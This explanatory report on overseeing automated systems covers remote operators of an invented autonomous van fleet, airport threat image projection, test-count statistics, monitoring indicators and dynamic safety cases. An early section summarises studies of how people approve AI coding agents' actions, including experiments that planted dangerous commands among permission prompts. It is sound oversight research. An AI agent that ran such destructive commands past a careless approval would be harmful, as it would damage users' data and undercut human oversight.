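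When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber said it used the system for coaching. Any employee could also report a concern and request a halt to testing. Among its changes to the car, Uber left Volvo's own emergency braking switched on. On the night of the collision, the car had lacked both an attentive operator and this braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations in Volvo's simulations.

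### How people approve the actions of software agents

AI coding agents write software and run commands on a person's computer, often asking permission first. A careless approval can delete data or expose passwords. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This raw acceptance rate does not establish over-trust, because most prompts are probably for safe commands.

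Anthropic also ran an experiment that comes much closer to measuring wrong acceptance. It hired 1,053 paid testers and, in each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so ordinary users might be more careful. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made such checks the default for many users.

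Users are more critical of the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them. They may find a plan easier to judge than a command, or have more opinions about it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show commands rather than their effects on files, and that some users turn the prompts off because they would otherwise face hundreds per session. If an employer requires approval for each action, turning off the prompts is a workaround, and the remedy may be to change the tool so that it prompts less often and shows what will change.

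Experienced users approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt the agent more. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted in The Greek Courier, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. The Decoder took the more sceptical view that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

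This pattern may not be over-trust. Experienced users may have switched from checking every action in advance to watching the agent and interrupting when it goes wrong. That is reasonable if they notice problems in time and can undo the damage. Some of the extra interruptions may also occur because a user who receives no prompts can object only by interrupting.

Greater skill may justify more delegation too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that an expert's instruction typically led to 12 actions by the agent and a novice's to five. Users with at least intermediate expertise achieved verified success in 28–33% of sessions, compared with 15% for novices. But expertise in a task is different from experience with the agent, and a successful session can still include a dangerous action that happened to do no harm.

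*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that those who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, but did not use more safeguards. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% against 43%). The data are self-reported and do not show how many of the approved actions were harmful.

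Counting interruptions also does not show how well users catch harmful actions. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers' most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A better test would plant harmful and harmless actions in the sessions of new and experienced users and compare how often each group stopped each kind. An interruption may come too late for a command that deletes data at once, so the test should count a harmful action as stopped only if the user stopped it in time.

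## Testing operators on rare events, and how many tests are enough

Under Claim B of the invented fleet's safety case, operators must answer at least 95% of safety-critical prompts correctly. Some of these prompts show a school bus loading children. If the fleet sends 10,000 requests a month and one in 2,000 shows a loading bus, the company's 30 operators together see five a month, and each operator sees one about every six months. At that rate, the company would need about a year to collect 59 cases, the smallest number that can support the claim with reasonable confidence, and a single operator would need almost 30 years to see that many.

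These few cases are also weak evidence. The company has to find them, and the log records a wrong "No" like any other answer. All five might come on clear mornings with an empty queue, which would reveal little about how operators perform on a dark, busy December afternoon. Any mistake may also have already put a child in danger. The company therefore has to create most of the evidence itself.

### Four ways to create a rare event

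| Method | Realism | Cost | Risk | Can operators tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator session | The operator's actions have consequences, but only those the designers programmed | High: equipment, staff and operators' time | None on the road | Yes |
| Announced drill | Real room, colleagues and phones, but an acted event | Moderate to high | Takes people away from real vehicles | Yes, and they know roughly when |
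| Replayed real case | Real pictures that do not react to the operator | Low, if the company saved the recordings | Very low outside live work | Usually |
| Planted test in live work | Ordinary shift, with its tiredness and interruptions | High to set up, low per test | May delay or misdirect a real vehicle | Not at the time, if the test is well made |

A simulator lets a company test events that it could never stage, but the results depend on how well the designers understood those events. Boring and Lau (2015), in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, point out that much remains unknown about how a nuclear plant behaves in a severe accident such as Fukushima. Simulating a vehicle fleet poses a similar problem, because nobody can be sure how a crowd will act around a stranded van.

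Simulator sessions also tend to present emergencies close together, which makes each one easier to catch. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes experiments on simulated video surveillance in which participants missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, but 25% when threats were more frequent. An operator who encounters six school buses in a one-hour session may therefore do better than on an ordinary shift.

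Drills are useful for testing work that involves other people, such as whether a firefighter's call reaches somebody who can move a van. They are a poor measure of how quickly operators notice a problem, because the operators are expecting one. Replays work well for testing how operators answer prompts, because reviewers can agree on the right answer in advance. They are unsuitable for testing remote driving because recorded road users can't react to the operator. For example, a recorded cyclist won't swerve when the operator brakes late.

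Planted tests come closest to measuring what Claim B is about. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed such tests in 1964 for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports have used them more than anyone else.

### How airports plant threats in X-ray images

Threat image projection, or TIP, adds a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener looks at the bag's image again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. The software also alerts screeners when they miss an artificial threat.

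Some systems instead show a recorded image of a whole bag with a threat inside. Staff can check beforehand that these images look realistic, but the method works only where the screener cannot see the real bags.

The usual measure is the hit rate, the share of artificial threats that a screener catches. European rules require extra training for screeners who fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise people for their scores. It therefore matters how much chance affects a score, since one screener may get easier images than another.

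Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. A common minimum is 0.7 for a first indication and 0.8 for decisions that affect individuals. In the first half-year, reliability reached 0.7 with 93 planted threats per screener and 0.8 with 159.

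By the last half-year these numbers had doubled, to 189 and 324, and about 82% of screeners had seen fewer than 324 images. The average hit rate had risen, so most screeners scored close to the maximum and the test no longer separated them well. The researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. They recommend replacing easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

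To check whether TIP scores reflected real ability, the researchers compared them with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching one. But hit rates were higher for planted threats than for real items, so a screener who catches 90% of planted threats will probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones.

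Part of the gap comes from where the software puts the threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine 600 TIP images from an airport. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. They estimate that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out bags with little in them lowered the detection rate by about ten percentage points. A fleet that inserts images of school buses into its tests might gain more from choosing difficult scenes, such as a bus half hidden by a lorry, than from making the inserted images more realistic.

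The airport's system also did not record each screener's false alarms. *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* describes a better design, in which employees received four malicious emails and four harmless networking emails over about five weeks, and the researchers counted both misses and false alarms. The invented company should likewise plant both school buses and parked coaches, so that it can calculate sensitivity (d′).

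### Whether planted tests make people better at the job

Planted tests make rare targets less rare, so operators might be less likely to miss them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, where students looked for a T among similar Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the researchers scattered 50 extra trials that always contained a T and were followed by feedback among 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials.

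In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra trials contained the same letter, students did not get better at detecting the other one. Eye tracking in a third experiment found that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often, which may explain the result. A company that plants only school buses may therefore make its operators better at spotting school buses but no better at spotting a fire hose across the road.

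*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports a less encouraging result. It compared two ways of using the same amount of labour in a simulated screening task. Either two people searched every image, or one person did and used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target. In the more realistic of the two experiments, the extra images made people more willing to report a target, which raised both hits and false alarms, but their ability to tell whether a target was present (sensitivity) stayed about the same.

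The two results are compatible, because Chen and Howe compared planted targets with a second observer, while Becker and colleagues compared them with no help. False alarms did not increase, so Becker and colleagues also concluded that their students had become better at telling targets from other shapes. But false alarms were so rare that a modest shift in willingness to say "yes" would have been hard to detect. Neither study used trained professionals, so a company should plant tests mainly to measure performance and not rely on them to improve it.

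A badly chosen test can worsen the performance of people who monitor continuously. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, participants watched for changes in a set of moving patterns, and some also had to respond to an occasional flashing red circle. The extra task narrowed the gap in detection between rare and common targets, but only because people missed more of the common ones. The circle looked nothing like the targets, so it may have competed with them for attention.

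If planted tests improve performance, the company has to keep planting them, because operators who passed while 2% of their prompts were tests might do worse once the tests stop. The earlier results would then no longer support Claim B.

### Safeguards before planting a test in live work

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets conditions for TIP. Under the January 2020 version, the system must not impair the X-ray equipment or give any sign that an artificial threat is coming. A message must follow each test without covering the image of the bag. Only authorised people may manage the system, and each screener must log in with a unique identifier. The national authority must regularly check that the images are realistic and up to date. The Commission has since amended the regulation, which is still in force.

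A fleet needs stricter safeguards than an airport, because a bag cannot drive away while the screener is busy with a test.

| What could go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| A real van acts on the answer to a test | Software that cannot pass test answers to any vehicle, proved on a test track first |
| A real van waits while its operator answers a test | No tests during incidents or when a request is waiting, and automatic cancellation if one arrives and nobody else is free |
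| An operator calls an ambulance to an artificial crash | Only events that operators can settle on the screen |
| An operator dismisses a real emergency as a test | The same required response to both, and an immediate message after each test |
| Test results distort other indicators | A hidden label on every test in the log |
| Operators feel tricked | Advance notice that tests happen, how often, and what managers may do with the results |

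The company should tell operators about the programme but not about individual tests. It should not discipline anyone over a few wrong answers, because even the airport's 93 planted threats per screener gave only a first indication.

The second safeguard creates a gap in the evidence. Claim B applies at the usual workload, but if the software plants tests only in quiet moments, operators will probably do better on them than they would on a busy evening. The company can fill this gap by giving operators the same prompts in a simulator with several requests waiting.

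### Why Claim B needs at least 59 tests

Imagine that operators are right exactly 95% of the time, the lowest rate that Claim B allows. The chance that they answer n independent tests without a mistake is 0.95ⁿ. For ten tests this is 60%, so a perfect score on ten tests is unremarkable. The company wants enough tests that operators at or below 95% would rarely get them all right. If "rarely" means no more than 5% of the time, it needs

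0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4.

The answer is therefore 59 tests, for which the chance is 4.8%. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. It does not mean that Claim B has a 95% probability of being true, because that probability also depends on what the company knew beforehand.

If the company allows one mistake, it has to add the chance of exactly one wrong answer:

0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

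Allowing one mistake requires 93 tests, and allowing two requires 124. These plans and the one that allows no mistakes are equally strict with operators who are right 95% of the time, but good operators are more likely to pass the longer ones.

| Mistakes allowed | Tests needed | Pass rate if operators are right 98% of the time | Pass rate if operators are right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
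| 0 | 59 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 87% |

With 59 tests, operators who comfortably meet Claim B would fail to demonstrate it 70% of the time. A failed demonstration therefore does not prove the claim false.

The company has to choose its test plan before testing starts. If it starts with 59 tests and extends the series to 93 after one wrong answer, operators who answer correctly 95% of the time get a second chance to pass, which raises their overall chance of passing from 4.8% to about 7.5%.

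Stricter claims require many more tests. To support a claim of 99% success, the company needs 299 tests without a mistake. For small failure rates, the number of tests needed is about three divided by the rate, so a claim of at most one mistake in 10,000 would need about 30,000 tests in a row without one.

### Whose performance the tests describe

Fifty-nine correct answers from one operator support a conclusion only about that operator. One correct answer from each of 59 randomly chosen operators supports a conclusion about the workforce average, which is what Claim B concerns, but the average can hide weak individuals. Suppose nine operators in ten are right 99% of the time and the tenth is right only 60% of the time. The average is just over 95%, so Claim B holds, yet one operator in ten misses 40% of the dangers. A single test would usually fail to identify that operator, who has a 60%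 chance of passing it.

If 2% of the invented fleet's 10,000 monthly requests are tests, the company runs 200 tests a month and reaches 59 in about nine days. Each of its 30 operators takes about seven a month, so reaching 59 per operator would take almost nine months. The company could use the monthly results to judge the team and each operator's longer record to look for individuals who need help.

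The calculation also assumes that tests are independent, meaning that one result does not help to predict another. Two tests of the same person usually break this assumption, because someone who got the first one right is more likely to get the second right too. A common approximation for the number of independent tests that a set is worth is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is the total number of tests, m is the number per operator, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same operator. With 60 tests, six for each of ten operators, and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 60 / 2 = 30. Thirty faultless tests support a success rate of only about 90%. Giving two tests to each of 30 operators raises the effective number to 50.

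Repeating a scenario causes the same problem. If 59 operators all watch one clip of a yellow bus in sunshine, the company learns only how operators respond to that clip. Operators tested later may also have heard about it from colleagues. Under EU rules, a screener should not normally see the same recorded image of a whole bag again within 12 months.

Testing more kinds of hazard also leaves fewer tests for each. If the company divides 60 tests equally among six kinds, each gets ten, and ten correct answers support a claim of only 74% accuracy. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) gives a military example in which a budget for at most 75 test runs had to cover 36 scenarios, or about two runs each. The invented company could run the full 59 tests for each kind of hazard that could kill somebody and accept a rougher estimate for the rest.

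### The nuclear industry's argument about statistics

A planted prompt may take 15 seconds to answer, while the final test of a nuclear control room, called integrated system validation, takes whole crews, a full-scale simulator and scenarios lasting an hour or more. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997), a method written for the US nuclear regulator, lists four things that such a test must get right: how it represents the plant, how it measures performance, how it is designed, and whether the statistics justify the conclusion.

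The fourth is the hardest to achieve. A Korean paper in the Nuclear Energy Agency's expert workshop proceedings, *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), describes a December 2014 validation with three crews and seven scenarios, for a total of 21 runs. Even if all 21 had been independent and faultless, they would have supported a success rate of only 87%, and runs that share crews and scenarios are not independent.

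The workshop's organisers asked whether inferential statistics, which draw conclusions about a population from a sample, make sense under these conditions. Boring and Lau give several reasons for doubt. Plants can spare few crews and seldom choose them or the scenarios at random. A complex plant can go wrong in practically unlimited ways, and nobody has a formal method for working out what share of them a set of scenarios covers. A conclusive answer to a narrow question can also be enough for scientists but not for a regulator, who cannot license a plant for half of its operating conditions.

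Abandoning statistics would still leave the uncertainty, though. In a paper for the workshop, Lau himself argued that the traditional criteria may be impractical, but the risks of accepting a bad design and rejecting a good one still matter. With few data, evaluators rely on experts' judgement, and Lau wanted research on when that judgement is reliable.

One proposed alternative is to run a series of coordinated tests as a plant's design develops, rather than relying on one at the end. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) reports that many of the workshop's experts considered this multi-stage approach among the most promising. It finds problems while they are still cheap to fix, but early results count towards validating the final design only if later changes did not affect them. Boring and Lau suggest using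 a safety case to combine these different kinds of evidence.

Lau also proposed that plants record and share results from operators' regular simulator training, which takes about five weeks a year in the United States. A plant could then compare one crew's results with those of many others. With enough earlier measurements, it could also compare a crew's results before and after a change, a method that medical researchers use when they have few patients. That could show whether a new display had slowed that crew down, but not how it would affect other crews.

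Sweden's nuclear regulator was considering structural equation modelling, which estimates how factors such as workload and teamwork jointly affect performance. The regulator's example used 308 simulated air combat engagements with four pilots in each. A method that needs so much data is unlikely to help a validation with only 21 runs.

Another option, which military testers have considered, is Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with earlier knowledge. The National Academies' *Linking Information Across the Acquisition Process* recommends it where experts know a lot and direct data are scarce. Suppose the invented company starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then counts its earlier simulator results as 40 correct answers. It needs only 18 more correct answers to be 95% sure of Claim B. If it counts the earlier results as 60 correct answers, Claim B passes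 before anyone takes a new test. A classic objection to Bayesian methods is that the starting assumptions can decide the result. AFIT, the US Air Force's graduate school, acknowledges this and recommends checking whether those assumptions guarantee acceptance.

Whatever the method, reporting only "pass" or "fail" leaves out useful information. The National Research Council points out that decision-makers also want to know how well a system performed and whether it nearly passed. If operators answer 57 of 59 tests correctly, Claim B lacks support, but the company can report an estimated success rate of 97%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 88% to just over 99%.

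A fleet can collect enough tests of single prompts to use ordinary statistics. It can't do so for a citywide power cut, and nuclear plants face much the same problem. An exercise with a full control room and dozens of simulated vans might take a whole shift, and at four a year, 59 exercises would take almost 15 years. The company can learn more by testing the parts separately, with planted prompts for operators' answers, computer simulations for the queue and drills for the emergency phone line. The few full exercises can then look for problems that appear only when everything happens at once.

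## Acting on the indicators and revising the safety case

The hypothetical company plants 200 tests a month. Half show a danger, such as a loading school bus, and half show something harmless, such as a parked coach. Operators normally get 2% of the dangerous scenes wrong, but this month they got 6 out of 100 wrong.

To act on that figure, the company checks the data, judges whether the change is more than chance, finds the claim it affects, limits the risk, looks for the cause, corrects it and revises the safety case. The order can change. If a real van had driven past a real school bus, the company should limit the risk at once, before doing the statistics.

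### Whether six failures are more than bad luck

Somebody should first watch the six recordings. The answer key may be wrong, or the video may not have loaded. A colleague may also have replaced easy clips with harder ones, which would raise the failure rate even if the operators had not gotten worse.

If the failures are genuine, the company can calculate how often luck alone would produce such a month. With a true failure rate of 2% and independent tests,

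P(6 or more failures) = 1 − Σ C(100, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.015,

where k runs from 0 to 5 and C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k tests out of 100. About one month in 65 would therefore look this bad even if nothing had changed. This is not the same as a 1.5% probability that this month was bad luck.

If one exhausted operator made four of the six errors, the tests were probably not independent, and months like this are more common than the formula predicts. The 2% also has to come from earlier months' data. *BeadWatch*, a paper on quality-control software for tissue-matching laboratories, warns that when limits are calculated from the data they are meant to check, one extreme result can widen them enough to go undetected.

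Six failures put this month's score at 94%, below the 95% in Claim B. But if operators' true failure rate were 5%, which just meets Claim B, they would still fail six or more tests in 38% of months. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that operators are doing worse than usual, but weak evidence that they no longer meet Claim B.

The company should investigate without waiting for stronger evidence. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vehicle whose pedestrian detection comfortably exceeded its safety requirement in testing. They set the trigger for a review at a miss rate 10% above the test result, a rate that still met the requirement. A trigger like this leaves time to act before the claim fails.

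### False signals from many indicators

A company that watches ten independent indicators, each with a 1.5% chance of a false signal every month, can expect

10 × 12 × 0.0155 = 1.9

false signals a year. It has an 85% chance of at least one. If it investigates each with the same urgency, managers may start to dismiss signals much as operators dismiss alerts.

A stricter threshold reduces false signals but misses more real declines. The table assumes that all ten indicators behave like the planted tests.

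| Threshold, out of 100 tests | Chance of a signal in a month if nothing has changed | False signals a year from ten indicators | Chance of a signal in a month if the failure rate has risen to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 failures | 5.1% | 6.1 | 72% |
| 6 failures | 1.5% | 1.9 | 56% |
| 8 failures | 0.09% | 0.1 | 25% |

No row is satisfactory by itself. If the failure rate tripled, the company would usually miss it in the first month with a threshold of eight. *Automated Cluster Detection of Health Care–Associated Infection*, a study of infection outbreaks in hospitals, found a similar trade-off. Watching several indicators in parallel worked worse than watching one when alarm thresholds were low, but better when they were higher.

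The company can combine a sensitive threshold with a strict one. Six failures could be a yellow signal, which calls for a check of the data, cheap temporary precautions and another 100 tests. Eight failures, or a second yellow in a row, could be a red signal, which requires a decision from a senior manager. If nothing has changed, the probability of two consecutive yellows is 0.0155², or about one in 4,200. But a normal second batch does not prove that the first was a fluke, because even with a true failure rate of 6%, a batch contains fewer than six failures 44% of the time.

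*Disease burden, influencing factors and trend-based surveillance of needlestick injuries* describes a trial version of such a system in a hospital. A department gets a yellow warning when its injuries exceed the 95% prediction interval and a red alarm when they exceed the 99% interval. The limits also adjust for each department's past record and for how busy the hospital is. A control room could similarly set different limits for night and day shifts, but it should not accept a poor night-shift record as the standard for those shifts.

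Nuclear regulators set the upper thresholds differently. According to *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the NRC put the first threshold where about 95% of plants would stay in the green band. Where it could link an indicator to risk, it set the next two at the points where the frequency of core damage rises by one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 per reactor per year. The first threshold identifies unusual performance, and the others mark a growing loss of safety margin. Even a plant beyond the highest threshold has some margin before it puts the public at undue risk, which gives the regulator time to act. The invented company could likewise base its yellow threshold on chance and its red one on how many wrong answers its vans can tolerate. Claim D needs no yellow threshold, because it allows no failures.

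Monthly thresholds are poor at detecting slow declines. If operators fail 4, 5, 4, 5, 4 and 5 tests in successive months, they never reach the threshold of six, but their total of 27 is more than double the expected 12. Chance alone would produce a total that high about once in 9,000 six-month periods. A cumulative-sum chart detects such declines by adding up each month's excess over an allowance. With an allowance of three failures a month, the running totals here would be 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* used simulation to set the alarm limits of such charts for a chosen probability of false alarms, and a fleet could do the same.

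### Reading indicators together

The company needs more than the planted tests to explain why operators made more mistakes. If their typical answer time also fell from 14 seconds to nine, haste is a likely cause, and the company should check whether supervisors have been pushing for speed. If operators took longer to answer, the cause is more likely to be harder scenes, worse video or tiredness. The company can also use the harmless half of the tests to check whether operators have become more reluctant to act or less able to tell buses from coaches.

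A fall in interventions is harder to interpret, because it could mean better vans or less attentive operators. Suppose operators overrule the vans' suggestions in 400 of 10,000 requests in January and 200 of 10,000 in June. In each month, reviewers examine 500 randomly chosen suggestions that operators accepted. For simplicity, assume operators were right every time they overruled a van.

| Invented fleet | January | June, if the vans improved | June, if operators became less attentive |
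|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions overruled | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong suggestions among 500 accepted ones | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Estimated wrong suggestions accepted that month | 96 | 39 | 294 |
| Estimated wrong suggestions in total | 496 | 239 | 494 |

In the last column, the vans made as many mistakes as in January, but operators caught only about 40% of them, down from about 80%. The intervention count is the same in both versions of June, so the difference shows up only in the sampled cases.

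Several indicators can turn bad for the same reason. A power cut, for example, can cause late pickups, long answers and abandoned handovers, and a manager who counts three failed claims may overlook their common cause. Good readings can also mislead. When the NRC compared its indicators with its earlier judgements of 17 plants, the indicators generally separated poor plants from superior ones but were less effective at distinguishing average plants. Some of the poor plants had problems, such as design faults, that no valid indicator covered. NRC's *ROP Framework* therefore describes a process in which the regulator considers indicators alongside inspection findings and inspectors check that the reported figures are accurate.

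### Limiting the risk and finding the cause

Until the invented company knows the cause, it would protect children better by keeping its vans away from school bus routes when the buses run than by requiring a second operator to confirm any answer that would send a van past a possible school bus. Both operators would see the same pictures on the same screen, so they might make the same mistake.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest temporary limits, including lower speeds, and in extreme cases taking the whole fleet out of service. The company should also revise the safety case for the interim period and state the limits in its top claim. It can instead reject the signal if it has good grounds, for example that it set the trigger wrongly or that other safeguards make up for the shortfall. It should record those grounds so that somebody can check them if the signal returns.

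Suppose all six failures happened after an update on the 10th of the month moved the side-camera view behind a tab, and in five of them the operator never opened the tab. The update is a plausible cause, but any six failures probably have something in common if people look hard enough. The company should therefore test the explanation on new cases. It could give operators fresh clips in a simulator, half with the old layout and half with the new one, and compare the error rates.

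The company also needs more than one good month to conclude that a correction worked. If the six failures were bad luck, there would probably be about two the next month whatever the company did, and a useless training course would appear to have cut failures by two-thirds.

### Choosing a response

In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) give rules for aviation. If the estimated risk has risen but is still below the target, the operating company either improves the weak safeguard or accepts the risk. If the risk is above the target, the company stops operating, reassesses the risk and adds safeguards or redesigns the system. These rules determine how urgent the response is, but the right remedy depends on the cause.

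| Response | When it fits | What it costs or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Add staff | Operators pick up requests late on ordinary days | Recruitment and training take time, and quiet shifts become quieter |
| Lower the number of vans per operator | Operators are overloaded and the company needs relief today | Fewer deliveries |
| Narrow the operating conditions | Errors cluster in one place, time of day or type of weather | Vans may still meet those conditions unexpectedly |
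| Change alerts or screens | Many operators make the same mistake | The new design needs its own tests |
| Retrain | Some operators cannot do what their colleagues can | Does little about bad tools or too much work |
| Strengthen the fallback | A late or missing answer is dangerous | Engineering takes time, and more stops may block more roads |
| Suspend service | Risk is above the limit and nothing else will reduce it quickly | Vans that are already stuck still need help |

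A company can fix a shortage of operators by adding staff or by withdrawing vehicles, and withdrawing vehicles can be much faster. In the example fleet, six operators are too few to meet Claim A if the average request takes four minutes to handle instead of three. By the Erlang C formula, the company could meet the claim again with eight operators, or with six operators and about 90 vans instead of 120. It could withdraw 30 vans the same afternoon and return them once two more operators had finished training.

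Neither measure would help with the hidden camera view. Extra staff would use the same bad screen, and retrained staff would still have to remember a tab that the designers could remove. Restoring the view is the obvious correction. A stronger fallback, such as a rule that stops vans from passing anything they classify as a possible school bus, would also protect against errors with other causes. But it would leave vans stuck behind parked coaches, so the company would need another way to release them.

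Suspending service early can prevent a backlog, but waiting too long makes it much less effective, as the San Francisco blackout showed. The company should decide in advance who can suspend service at night and at what threshold, so that an operator with 40 vans in the queue does not have to find a director first.

### Repairing the argument

After the screen is fixed, the safety case also needs checking, because it may still cite tests that operators took with the old layout. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, describe how to find the affected claims. If a piece of evidence becomes doubtful, the engineer checks the claims above it that rely on it. If an assumption or operating condition changes, the engineer also checks every claim below that depends on it. The operators' screen is part of the conditions for Claim B, but remote drivers use it too,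 so the redesign also calls Claim C into question.

Some changes are easy to overlook because nobody decided to make them. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British train cabs. A safety case may assume that drivers respond to the buzzer, but a driver who hears it too often may learn to cancel it without thinking. The safety argument then no longer holds, even though the equipment has not changed.

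They suggest three ways to repair a damaged argument: weaken the requirement, restrict the conditions, or find more evidence. The invented company could lower the threshold in Claim B to 90%, keep its vans off school bus routes permanently, or restore the camera view and run new tests. Lowering the threshold takes the least work and is the easiest to abuse. It would be reasonable only if something else made wrong answers less dangerous. Any repair can also damage another part of the argument. For example, longer routes around schools might take vans onto streets where the video connection is poor.

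An argument is more likely to hold after a change if it has a margin and more than one kind of evidence. In Kelly and McDermid's example, a reactor's control system has to respond within five seconds. Analysis of the software gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest time in tests is 2.4 seconds. If engineers find a flaw in the analysis tool, the test result still supports the claim, though the argument is weaker until they repeat the analysis. Claim B has a similar margin when operators normally get 98% of tests right and need only 95%.

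Engineers should also record why they left a claim unchanged. If the company decides that the new screen does not affect Claim A, a short note explaining why lets a later reviewer challenge that decision.

### Dynamic safety cases

A company might review a conventional safety case once a year. A dynamic safety case instead links each important claim to the data that could undermine it, so that a change in the data prompts a change in the argument. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, a 2015 paper by Denney, Pai and Habli, introduced the idea using an example from aviation.

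Later work tries to calculate how much the risk has changed. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, are mainly concerned with practical drift, in which everyday compromises gradually raise the risk above the approved level without causing an accident. Their illustrative example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. One safeguard switches off the camera-based steering when it goes wrong, and it worked in 24 of 32 flight tests. The operating company then relaxes it to get aircraft off the runway sooner, and it works in six of the next ten cases. Combining the two sets of results gives

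(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 0.71,

down from 0.75. The estimated probability of running off the side of the runway rises by about half, partly because the new data also suggest that runway markings are obscured more often than expected. On the standard risk chart, however, the aircraft stays in the same category. When the company relaxes the emergency braking too, the probability reaches about 15 times its original value and exceeds the target. A manager who had checked only the category would have seen no warning after the first change.

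The hypothetical company could drift in the same way if it added ten vans in spring and shortened a check in summer. It should therefore compare its current risk with the level in the approved safety case as well as with last month's risk.

A combined average also responds slowly to bad news. Add this month's six failures to 24 in the previous 1,200 tests, and the estimated failure rate rises only from 2% to 2.3%. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, designed their method to react faster. It divides the evidence for a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For r passes and s failures, these are

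belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

This month's 94 passes and six failures give a belief of 0.92, a disbelief of 0.06 and an uncertainty of 0.02. Five passes in five tests would give a belief of only 0.71 and an uncertainty of 0.29, so a perfect score on a few tests still leaves considerable uncertainty. When the method combines new results with old ones, passes raise belief in the claim gradually, while failures immediately turn some of it into disbelief. Herd and colleagues chose this penalty to get a prompt response, so the company should not read the result as the probability that Claim B is true.

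Herd and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to detect traffic cones at roadworks. The simulator provided the true position of every cone, which a car on a real road would not have. Planted tests give a control room a similar advantage, because the company knows the right answers in advance. To prevent overreaction, Herd and colleagues suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set period or number of observations. That is sensible for retraining software, but a fleet should act after the first incident that endangers a child.

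Other researchers want to automate more of the process. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes software that links monitoring results to individual claims and can strengthen, weaken or reopen them. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that many monitors report only whether a system has broken a limit, and that it may be unclear whether a case belongs to a condition such as rain or night. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), which covers robots that work beside people, reports that practical applications are still scarce. A fleet with four claims can probably start with a spreadsheet that lists each claim's indicators, thresholds, evidence dates and owner. Software becomes more useful when there are too many links for one person to follow.

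### Changes that call for fresh validation

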